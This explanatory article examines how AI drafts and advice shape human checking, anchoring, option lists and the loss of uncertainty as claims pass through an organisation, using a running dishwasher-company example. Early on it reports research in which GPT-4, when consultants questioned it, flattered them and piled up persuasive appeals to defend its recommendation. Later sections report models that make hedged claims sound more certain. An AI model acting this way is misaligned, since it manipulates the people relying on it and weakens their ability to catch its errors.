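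Some consultants did try to check the AI's answers. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes later research by a team that included Dell'Acqua. The team studied 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4's answers while choosing which clothing brand a fictitious company should invest in. The records contained 4,339 prompts.

When a consultant asked for justification, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support its original recommendation. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. Further questions brought a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and rapport with the consultant. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include those who never challenged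 the model.

Current models don't always respond this way. In Okumura's experiment with unsupported causal claims, a single request to reconsider the causal relationships restored caution in most answers. But that request pointed to the weakness, and a consultant who doesn't know where it is can only ask something like "Are you sure?"

An analyst who questions the model about a figure still needs to check it against the trade report. The model may produce an argument for a wrong figure that persuades the analyst to keep it, or it may respond to a mistaken objection by replacing a correct figure with a wrong one.

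### Calling the AI an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and places on the organization chart. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organizations listed AI agents on these charts. To test whether this affects checking, the researchers gave managers five documents containing planted errors and told each manager that an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee had produced them. All three groups got the same documents and had 20 minutes to review as many as they could, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026).

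Across all the managers, labeling the work as an AI employee's rather than an AI tool's had no statistically significant effect. But managers whose organizations already listed AI agents on their org charts caught 16% fewer errors when they believed the work came from an AI employee than when they believed it came from a tool. With the employee label, they were also 44% more likely to ask for an additional review, and they placed more of the responsibility on the AI system and less on themselves. *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, quotes a manager whose organization has an agent named Kevin. People there respond to errors by asking, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?"

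The result for this smaller group deserves some caution because, if all its members took part in the experiment, there were only about 290, or fewer than 100 for each label. Their organizations also tended to be larger and more enthusiastic about AI, so the chart itself may not have caused the difference. BCG employs three of the four researchers. Its summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) gives the effect as 18% fewer errors without mentioning that it appeared in only some organizations, so readers would reasonably assume that the label affected managers in general.

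Managers who believed they were checking the work of an AI tool must have caught about 44% of the planted errors, because a fall of 7 percentage points amounts to 16% only from that starting rate. They were experienced and had explicit instructions to review the documents, but they still missed more than half of the errors in the time they had. Most of the problem would therefore remain if an organization stopped calling its AI an "employee".

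The extra requests for review might make up for some of the missed errors. But suppose the finance manager at the dishwasher company sends the business case to a colleague for a second look, and the colleague assumes the finance manager has already checked the figures. The company then has a record of two reviews, even though nobody opened the trade report.

### Ignoring good advice

People can also trust AI too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, and to judge it more harshly than a person who made the same mistake. If an analyst stops using a good research tool after one embarrassing error, the company's memos may get worse.

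*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to errors. 577 US adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, depending on the group. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

| Failures seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected reward at the same success rate |
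|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People relied less on the tool after seeing more errors, but their bids fell by only 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20 cents. They undervalued the tool most when it was most reliable. Some of this caution may have been sensible, because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and could have expected to do this badly. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

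The participants saw every failure, which is unusual in office work. An analyst who doesn't check the model's claims will mistake its errors for successes, so the analyst's trust may keep growing whatever the true error rate is.

Shaw and Nave's puzzles also show how much people can lose by not taking advice. Even when the assistant had the right answer, participants failed to solve 29% of the puzzles. They rarely rejected a correct answer they had seen, so most of these failures probably came from not asking the assistant.

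### When it makes sense not to check

Relying on a source without checking it is often reasonable. Hardly anyone recalculates a bank statement, and a manager who verified every sentence staff wrote would have little time for anything else. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to an AI system may be the best choice when the system is statistically better.

In one experiment, an AI assistant gave wrong answers to about half the puzzles, but participants with access to it solved about 51% on average, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people had used it the same way regardless of its accuracy, it would have improved their results as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. These puzzles are unusually hard for people, so the threshold would be higher for work people normally do well.

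A simple calculation shows when a check is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that a claim is wrong, *d* the chance that checking would reveal the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose one claim in 20 is wrong, a check always finds the error, and each check takes the analyst 15 minutes, which costs the company €15. Checking a claim is then worthwhile only if an error would cost more than €300. A slightly wrong wage for warehouse staff in a first memo might not cost that much, but a wrong market size easily would, because the company is about to spend €6 million based on that figure.

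If a better model reduces the error rate to one in 100, the threshold rises from €300 to €1,500. People who respond sensibly will therefore check fewer claims, and each remaining error will be more likely to go unnoticed. The company may still be better off, as long as people keep checking the claims that large decisions depend on.

In practice, the analyst doesn't know most of these numbers. A model's overall error rate is a poor guide to whether any one claim is wrong. The possible loss is also hard to foresee at the idea stage, when the analyst has been asked for two pages of background, before anyone has mentioned a warehouse.

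Even an analyst who knew all the numbers might skip the check. Looking up all 20 claims would take five hours. The analyst's manager would notice that delay, but probably nobody would trace a wrong market size back to the analyst.

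## How does an AI first draft limit what a team goes on to consider?

An AI first draft can pull a team's later estimates toward its own figures, and its list of options tends to become the list that people discuss. Psychologists demonstrated both effects long before chatbots existed. The evidence on AI is newer and more mixed. In one field experiment, AI advice led people to reject many ideas they would otherwise have passed, although some of that advice improved their choices.

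### The pull of a first number

A first framing, like a first figure, can anchor people's judgment even when they try to adjust away from it. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune numbered 0 to 100 in front of participants. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number the wheel stopped at, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

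Everyone could see that the wheel's number had nothing to do with the United Nations. A model's estimate usually carries some information, so the dishwasher company's staff would be right to give it some weight. But suppose the head of sales finds €480 million a little high and cuts it by a quarter to be safe. The new figure, €360 million, looks cautious but is still twice the true size of the Polish market.

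Algorithmic scores can have a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a study in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make decisions from pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Those who saw the score anchored on it, and it did not make their decisions more accurate.

### Options that never come up

Missing options are harder to deal with, because people don't notice how much is missing. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start and asked what share of failures each reason explained. People who saw the full diagram put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". A second group saw the diagram with three branches removed, including faults in the ignition and the starting system. Had they noticed the gaps, they should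 have put about 47% under "all other problems", but they put only 14% there. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing.

Unlike that diagram, which had a box for other problems, a memo that compares opening a Polish subsidiary with staying out of Poland has no place for other options, so nothing prompts the head of sales to think of selling through a distributor.

### The competence shadow

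In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) models this problem mathematically for safety engineering. Before a company sells a robot that helps elderly people at home, for example, engineers list the ways it could hurt someone. The model estimates what share of the real hazards ends up on the list when an AI writes the first draft and a person reviews it. The "shadow" is everything the draft keeps the reviewer from considering.

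The model includes four effects. *Scope framing* means reviewers mostly think of hazards like those already in the draft. If the AI lists mechanical failures and collisions, an engineer will readily add another collision, but may not think of a resident with dementia who doesn't understand the robot's warning signal. Reviewers also spend most of their *attention* on verifying the draft, because that task has a clear end and searching for missing hazards doesn't. If they find a hazard the AI didn't list, *self-doubt* may lead them to drop it. Finally, managers who see a draft appear in minutes *compress the schedule*.

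Siddique assigns each effect a number for the share of the reviewer's ability that remains after it. The last column below shows how many of 100 real hazards the AI and the reviewer together find as the effects accumulate.

| Effect | Share that survives | Hazards found out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None: the reviewer searches as well as without a draft | 1 | 95 |
| Scope framing | 0.8 | 89 |
| Attention spent on verifying | 0.3 | 72 |
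| Self-doubt | 0.7 | 70 |
| Compressed schedule | 0.6 | 68 |

For one reviewer, the formula is

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × α × γ × q_h

Here Q is the share of hazards on the final list, q_AI is the share the AI finds and q_h is the share a person would find alone. The first three effects multiply to give α = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168, and γ = 0.6 is the share of the schedule that remains. Siddique sets q_AI at 0.65 and q_h at 0.85, so

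Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68.

Out of 100 hazards, the AI finds 65 and misses 35. An unhurried person working without the draft would find about 30 of those 35, but someone reviewing the draft finds only three. The final list therefore has 68 hazards, while the person working alone would have found 85.

Reversing the order gives a much better result. If the person writes a list first and the AI then looks for gaps,

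Q = 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90.

The AI could find 65% of the 15 hazards that the person missed, or about 10. Siddique lowers that number once because the person's list also narrows the AI's search, and again because the person rejects some of the AI's suggestions. That leaves about five extra hazards.

### Testing the model

Siddique chose these values to illustrate the theory, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Even q_AI is a guess. An early study that Siddique cites found that 64% of a language model's responses about hazards contained useful information, but this doesn't show what share of all the hazards the model found.

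The value for attention matters most. It rests on the assumption that a reviewer who spends 30% of the time searching finds 30% as much. Reviewers usually find more in the first hour of a search than in the last, so the real loss is probably smaller.

According to Siddique, the main conclusions hold for a wide range of values, and the formula offers a simple way to test this. To match the person working alone, the reviewer would have to find 20 of the 35 hazards that the AI missed, about two-thirds of what the same person would find without a draft. Under Siddique's values, the reviewer finds a tenth of what they would find without one. A company could measure this in its own staff by deleting known items from a draft and comparing how many of them reviewers put back with how many they list when they start from nothing.

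The model also assumes that reviewers never delete a real hazard the AI found and never keep a false one. This assumption is generous, since Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions ChatGPT listed. It also means that reviewers spend 70% of their effort verifying the draft but get no credit in the score for removing errors.

Siddique's break-even point contains a mistake. The paper says that starting with the AI's draft is at least as good as the person alone once q_AI reaches 0.74. Its own formula gives

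q_h × (1 − αγ) ÷ (1 − αγ × q_h) = 0.85 × 0.8992 ÷ 0.9143 = 0.836.

If an AI found 74% of the hazards and the reviewer found 8.57% of the rest, the final list would contain only 76% of them (0.74 + 0.26 × 0.0857 = 0.76). The correct threshold for matching the 85% that a person finds alone is about 84%, because the reviewer adds so little. The more the AI's draft keeps the reviewer from noticing other hazards, the closer the threshold gets to 85%. Only an AI that found more than 85% by itself would make the AI-first order better than a person alone, however strong that effect was.

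Siddique's comparison of different ways of working is also uneven. The figure for a third arrangement, in which people and the AI work separately and then combine their lists, is 0.88, but it uses three people. The person-first figure leaves out time pressure, although Siddique's definition says that time pressure applies. Using one person and the same schedule throughout gives a fairer comparison:

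| Way of working | Siddique's figure | One person, full time | One person, 40% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| AI first, then person | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Person first, then AI | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Separately, then combined | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |

The 0.84 can't be right, because a combined list can't contain fewer hazards than either list alone. It must come from an inconsistency in how the model treats blind spots that people and AI share.

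The last column matters more. Siddique's main result compares a hurried reviewer with an unhurried person. If the deadline was going to be short anyway, the AI draft raises the result from 0.51 to 0.68, and the person-first order has no advantage over it. Siddique would reply that managers shorten the deadline because of the AI draft. That is plausible, but a company could avoid this part of the damage by not shortening the deadline.

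### How AI advice changed which ideas survived

Teams also lose proposed ideas when an early reviewer rejects them. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, tested how AI advice affects this step at MIT Solve, which funds start-ups working on social problems. They asked 228 people, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 real proposals on fair access to health care. Each person worked under two of three conditions, in random order: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the proposal, or with the recommendation and a written explanation.

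People agreed with the AI's verdict 54% of the time when they couldn't see it, 73% when they saw only the recommendation, and 75% when they also saw the explanation. The effect depended on whether the AI's objection was fairly factual, such as that a product had no prototype, or a matter of judgment, such as whether a proposal was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

| What the AI advised | Passed by people without AI | Passed with the recommendation | Passed with recommendation and explanation |
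|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Fail, on factual grounds | 41% | 18% | 21% |
| Fail, on a matter of judgment | 76% | 56% | 45% |

People who couldn't see the AI's advice passed three-quarters of the proposals that it rejected on matters of judgment. People who saw the advice with an explanation passed fewer than half. The advice shifted experts' decisions about as much as students'. If the dishwasher company's model had written a fluent paragraph on why distributors don't work in Poland, the team might have been more likely to drop the idea than after a plain "no".

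The screeners had a timer of two and a half minutes for each proposal, so they may have relied on the advice more than people with more time would. The researchers also deliberately set the AI's cut-off so that it would reject more than half of the proposals, and they call the exact level somewhat arbitrary. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* presents the stricter screening as a sign of rigor, but a higher rejection rate shows rigor only if the rejected proposals deserved to fail.

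Lane and colleagues therefore compared the decisions with outside judges' ratings. In the working paper, people who saw AI recommendations without explanations chose better proposals than people who also saw explanations or people who had no AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports that both groups with AI did better than people without it, but that explanations may have led people to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only recommendations without explanations improved decisions, while explanations caused more rejections of proposals that an expert panel would have advanced. The accounts disagree about whether recommendations with explanations are better than no AI advice, but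 none found that they were better than recommendations alone.

In the Foster School of Business's *AI in the Driver's Seat*, Boussioux says the advice helped people who knew nothing about the subject judge proposals about as well as experts, though it did not make anyone faster.

When screening wrongly excludes an option, the error is hard to undo because later reviewers see only the options that remain. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (2026) compared a language model with a much simpler method based on word frequencies in a national funding program. The two methods disagreed on 314 proposals, 220 of which the language model rejected and the simpler method kept. The language model also wrongly excluded more proposals than the simpler method did.

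Human reviewers are a low standard to compare a model against, however, because they agree only weakly with each other. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six models score 2,267 British grant applications. The best model's scores had an average correlation of 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The reviewers' correlation with each other was only 0.24. The gap was much wider at the final panel stage, with 0.14 for the model and 0.38 for the reviewers.

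New ideas may be especially likely to be overlooked. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that AI-written reviews of papers focus less on novelty than expert reviews do. According to Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, small changes in how researchers set up the test can produce very different answers to the same question.

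When an AI draft leaves an option out of a memo, there is no applicant to complain, as there is when AI screening rejects a grant proposal. After a backlash against "AI triage" of proposals for cybersecurity research, the funder CRANE agreed in October 2026 to look again at every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

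### Ideas that look better before anyone tries them

A model's suggestions can also crowd out a team's own ideas by looking more promising. To test whether AI ideas really are better, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas for studies of language technology in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*. They randomly assigned 24 of the researchers an idea from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 an idea from a human expert, without saying which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each on the work and could not change the core of the idea. Experts who didn't know where the ideas came from then wrote 181 reviews of the results.

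| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored clearly higher than the human ideas. After execution they had lost that lead, and their scores had fallen significantly more. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that the AI ideas ended up worse. People spent an average of 94 hours on the AI ideas and 113 on the human ideas, which may explain part of the fall. The model dates from 2024, and a current one might produce ideas whose scores fall less.

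The scores before execution were generally a poor guide to the scores afterwards, and among the AI ideas, the more exciting ones tended to do worse. A team that chose between its own ideas and the model's by picking whichever looked best would mostly pick the model's, and would never find out how its own would have done.

### When everyone asks the same model

AI can also make different people's lists of ideas more alike, even when each list improves. In *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories, some with story ideas from GPT-4. Judges rated the AI-assisted stories as more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but these stories resembled each other more than those written without AI.

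Business ideas show the same pattern. When Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested consultants at Boston Consulting Group, those with GPT-4 had better product ideas, but the ideas varied less. In *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (2025), Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch reanalyzed experiments in which one task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle", independently of one another.

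This matters most when a company consults several people to get different ideas. If five managers at the dishwasher company each ask the same model before a meeting about Poland, all five may arrive with a plan for a subsidiary. They could easily take the agreement as a sign that the plan is good.

A model can nevertheless widen the range of ideas that one person considers. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developed product ideas alone or in pairs. Without AI, research staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones. With AI, both groups proposed a more balanced mix. This is compatible with the studies of similarity, since people can move beyond their own specialty and still propose ideas similar to those of everyone else who used the model.

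How people ask also affects how varied the AI's ideas are. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Terwiesch tried 35 ways of asking GPT-4 for new products for students. Most produced less varied sets of ideas than groups of people did. But when the model was told to list short ideas first and then revise them to be bolder and more different, the variety came close to that of the human groups. Siddique cites a tool for safety engineers in which a person first lists the causes of a possible failure and the AI then suggests more. At the dishwasher company, the analyst could have written down the two obvious options and asked the model for five ways to sell in Poland without opening a subsidiary. The model would very probably have suggested using a distributor.

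## How does a tentative claim become an accepted premise as it is passed on?

A tentative claim can become a premise without anyone deciding that it is true. Each person who passes it on shortens it, and the doubts are the easiest part to cut. Colleagues then take one another's acceptance as evidence, and reviewers assume that somebody else has checked it. This happened long before AI, but models often make claims sound more certain when rewriting them. When everybody consults the same model, one guess can also look like the opinion of several people.

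### How the doubts drop out

James March and Herbert Simon named this process *uncertainty absorption* in *Organizations* (1958). Someone who receives a conclusion without the evidence behind it can't judge how strong that evidence is and can only decide how far to trust the sender. March and Simon noted that this gives influence to whoever draws the conclusion, because everyone later in the chain relies on that person's judgment.

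At the dishwasher company, the wrong market size might go through four wordings:

| Document | Wording | What a reader is likely to question |
|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | "One estimate suggests that the Polish market may be worth around €480 million a year." | Whose estimate it is, and what other estimates there are |
| Team memo | "The Polish market is worth around €480 million a year." | Where the figure comes from |
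| Business case | "A 5% share of the €480 million Polish market gives sales of €24 million a year." | Whether 5% is realistic |
| Budget | 24.0 | Whether the sales team can reach the target |

The people in this chain drop the caveats for practical reasons, not to deceive anyone. The analyst cuts "one estimate suggests" because the head of sales wants a short memo. The finance manager cuts "may be worth around" because calculating 5% requires a single number. The budget then shows no uncertainty unless somebody adds a column for it. Organizations also need people to simplify evidence in this way, since a budget committee that read the evidence behind every line would never finish.

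Calculations can hide uncertainty too. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* describes how the estimated value of a company depends on its future cash flows, which depend on oil prices, tax policy and other things the valuation model leaves out. Investors who know this treat the result with caution. The budget committee has less chance to be cautious because it sees only the €24 million.

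The first wording in the table also assumes that the model expressed doubt, which it might not have done. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which models used few hedging words such as "possibly". In one of those studies, the models' stated confidence averaged 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were. A model may also write "one estimate suggests" when no such estimate exists.

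### What happens to "may" when a model rewrites it

Staff can now ask a model to do the shortening. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, tested how this affects how certain a claim sounds. They gave five models single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and asked for either a paraphrase or a version for newspaper readers or patients. Another model then judged whether each rewrite or its original sounded more certain, without knowing which was which. One radiology report gave lung disease as a possible explanation for something on an X-ray, and the paraphrase gave it as the cause.

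The models changed the level of certainty in 38–64% of cases when they paraphrased scientific findings, and in 44–75% when they rewrote the findings as newspaper reports. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a claim sound more certain as less certain. By the same measure, human-written news reports about the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases. That comparison is loose, because the journalists had a different task and were free to choose their content.

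Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one rewrite and 40% after five. With the scientific sentences, most of the change came in the first rewrite. A company therefore can't assume that a memo still conveys its original uncertainty because a model has rewritten it only once.

These percentages are rough because people agreed only weakly about which of two sentences sounded more certain, although the judging model matched their average view better than a typical person did. The problem was smaller in whole documents, where models changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims they carried over from academic abstracts and 2–5% of the sentences from medical reports. Larger models did better in some cases. On the newspaper task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the findings, compared with 75% for Haiku, but GPT-5.4 did no better than its smallest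 version.

Belem and colleagues also instructed the models to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the certainty of the original. On the newspaper task, this reduced the average rate of changes from 64% to 42%. The models no longer exaggerated more often than they understated, but a manager reading a particular memo would still have to compare it with the original.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) studied longer chains in *Lost Before Translation*, using Gemini 3.0 Flash. They started with an invented news item about a city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. The item included a councilman's warning that the budget was likely to increase. Each copy of the model passed on "the important parts" to the next, 100 times in a row, and the researchers ran 100 such chains.

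On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived. The hedges had a half-life of one step, while the sum of money was among the details most likely to last to the end. Readers of the final version would probably learn what the city planned to spend, but not that a councilman expected it to spend more. Offices don't pass a memo along 100 times, but most of the hedges disappeared in the first few steps. The study followed one short article through one model, and the model was told to share the important parts, which encouraged cutting.

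In a second experiment, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from extremely hesitant to absurdly certain. After 100 steps, all ten expressed nearly the same moderate level of confidence. The model had made the hesitant versions firmer, but it had also toned down the overconfident ones, which changed more. A reader would then be unable to tell a wild guess from an official statistic, because both would be stated with moderate confidence.

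A system's design can also remove the doubts attached to a claim. *Trustworthy LLM-Mediated Communication* (2025) evaluated a set of AI agents that interview an author, store what they learn and answer readers' questions. The storage format didn't adequately separate facts from inferences and uncertain claims, so the agents presented all of them with equal confidence. A better model wouldn't fix this if the format still had no place to record uncertainty.

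Even when a claim is passed on with its uncertainty noted, the note may not affect the decision. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026), a review of research, found little guidance on how organizations should respond to uncertainty in their records, such as when to require a further review. If the budget committee reads "€480 million (low confidence)", somebody still has to decide whether low confidence is a reason to delay the warehouse.

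### When each person follows the last

People also set aside their own doubts when their colleagues seem to agree. In an *information cascade*, each person follows those before them and ignores what they know themselves. Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that this can happen even when everyone reasons sensibly.

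Suppose the dishwasher company's managers take turns saying whether Poland is a good market. Before the meeting, yes and no are equally likely to be right. Each manager has one private piece of information, such as a conversation with a Polish hotel owner, and it points to the right answer two times in three. They hear one another's answers but not the reasons.

The first manager gives a verdict based on their own information. If the second manager's information supports the same verdict, they repeat it. If it supports the opposite verdict, the evidence is evenly balanced, and we assume that an undecided person follows their own information. The first two verdicts therefore reveal what both managers know.

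Now suppose both said yes, but the third manager's information favors no. Each piece of information doubles the odds of the answer it favors, so the odds are 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or 2 to 1, in favor of yes, and the third manager says yes. The fourth manager knows that the third would have said yes in any case, so learns nothing from that answer. The fourth therefore faces the same choice and says yes, as does everyone after.

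If the first two managers disagree, their information cancels out, and the third starts afresh. Each new pair therefore has three possible results:

- Both are right, with a chance of 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the group settles on the right answer.
- Both are wrong, with a chance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the group settles on the wrong answer.
- They disagree, with a chance of 4/9, and the process starts again.

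A disagreement only delays the outcome, so the chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is

(1/9) ÷ (4/9 + 1/9) = 1/5.

Adding more managers doesn't improve on this. After ten have spoken, the chance that the group hasn't settled is less than 2%, and nobody who speaks after it settles adds any information. If 11 managers wrote down their verdicts separately and took a majority vote, they would be wrong only 12% of the time. With 101 managers, they would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. The managers had the same information in both cases, but when they spoke in turn, the group didn't use most of it.

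Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the idea in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), with students who guessed which of two urns a ball had come from. Cascades formed in most rounds where they were possible. Managers in real meetings have more chances to avoid a cascade, because they can explain their verdicts. If the first two had said that they had each spoken to only one hotel owner, the third might have mentioned the contrary information. A cascade depends on so little evidence that one good trade report should end it, if somebody looks for one.

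### When everyone has asked the same model

Suppose the managers have no contacts in Poland, and each of them asks the same model before the meeting. The model gives them all the same answer, and its answers are right two times in three. The group will be wrong a third of the time, whether it has five members or 101, and a secret ballot won't help.

Someone who thought five matching verdicts were independent would put the odds that they were right at 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, a probability of about 97%. The real odds are 2 to 1, or about 67%.

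The model could still be worth using. If it were right 90% of the time, it would do better than managers who speak in turn, who are right 80% of the time, and slightly better than the vote by 11 managers. But when it was wrong, no one in the meeting would disagree, so the managers would have no sign that they needed to check.

The worst results may come when some managers have asked the model and others have information of their own. Suppose the first two managers repeat the model's answer, and the third has heard from a Polish distributor that few hotels are buying. If the third assumes that the other two reached their views separately, the odds are 2 to 1 against the distributor, and the third keeps quiet. If the third knows that both views came from one chat answer, the odds are even, and by the same rule the third should speak up. Noting where the first two got their view would therefore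 change what the third ought to say.

Asking several different models would only partly solve the problem, because they can share the same errors, as the models in Okumura's experiment did.

### What five reviewers can miss

Even a low error rate adds up when a memo makes many claims. If a memo makes 20 claims, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. The chance that at least one is wrong is therefore about 46%.

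Real errors may come in groups. If all 20 claims in a memo came from one source and were either all right or all wrong, the chance of any error would be only 3%, but if there were an error, all 20 claims would be wrong. The average is 0.6 errors per memo whether or not errors are grouped.

Five people now review the memo. Assume that they correct every error they find and never introduce a new one.

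| How they review it | Errors that get through | Chance that the memo still has an error |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks anything | 100% | 46% |
| Each independently catches half of the errors | 3% | 2% |
| Each catches a tenth, because they assume someone else looked | 59% | 30% |
| All five rely on one shared check that catches half | 50% | 26% |

If five reviewers each catch half of the errors that reach them, about 3% of the errors get through (0.5⁵), compared with about 59% if each catches only a tenth (0.9⁵). One reviewer who catches half would therefore do better than five who each catch a tenth, although a memo with five signatures looks safer.

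A catch rate of one half is fairly realistic, since the managers in Wiles and colleagues' experiment did slightly worse than that with work they believed came from an AI tool. Independence is harder to believe, because an error that fools one reviewer will often fool the next. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer catches 10%. Each person still catches half overall. But the share that gets past all five is

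½ × 0.1⁵ + ½ × 0.9⁵ = 0.30,

or ten times as many as in the independent case. A plausible market size is probably one of the hard errors. Adding a sixth reviewer who also reads for plausibility would do little about it, while one person with the trade report would find it at once.

A reviewer's silence can also mislead the next person, who cannot tell whether the reviewer found nothing or never looked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) examined the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts after a piece of foam struck the wing during launch. The shuttle program had several levels of review, but the board found that its safety processes stayed silent and that people throughout the organization had come to accept foam strikes.

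How much a board trusts AI also affects whether it approves flawed proposals, at least in simulations. Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, created company boards of AI agents and gave them all the same AI-written analysis of each proposal. Some proposals had a fatal flaw, such as numbers that didn't add up. Boards told to trust AI approved 86.5% of the flawed proposals, while boards told to be skeptical of it approved 14.9%. Both kinds of board approved 97.5% of the sound proposals.

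No human took part, and the agents may have just been acting out their instructions, so the percentages don't show how real directors would behave. The flaws were also visible in the proposals, whereas a skeptical board could read the dishwasher company's business case closely and find nothing wrong with the €480 million figure.

### How citations turned a hypothesis into a fact

A weak claim should be easier to expose in a journal than in a company memo, because scientists have to cite their sources and other scientists can look them up. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a weak claim that spread through journals anyway. Beta amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and many researchers believed that it was also produced in, and damaged, the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. Greenberg found 242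 papers that addressed this belief and mapped the 675 citations for their statements about it.

Four experimental papers supported the claim, all from the same laboratory and all with major technical weaknesses. Six others weakened or contradicted it, including two from that same laboratory. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these experiments. Nobody published a rebuttal of the critical results, and other researchers mostly didn't mention them.

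Many authors cited review articles instead of the experiments. Greenberg counted the chains of supportive citations linking papers on the claim and found that 95% passed through four reviews by one research group. These reviews contained no new data on the claim. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, so the claim would have looked well supported to a newcomer.

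The wording of part of the belief changed in almost the same way as that of the Polish market size. One paper suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease. A later paper cited it but stated as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of the 37 citations for claims about this timing, nine led to papers with nothing on the subject.

The claim was also used to justify research funding. Greenberg obtained nine research proposals that the US National Institutes of Health had funded, and found selective or distorted citation in eight. One proposal justified its research by stating that the protein builds up early in the disease. It cited two papers, but one had presented this as a hypothesis and the other had described it only as likely.

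Greenberg didn't test whether the claim was true, and other readers might classify some of the citations differently. The study also covers only one belief, but *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern among studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article questioning its effectiveness received only two citations.

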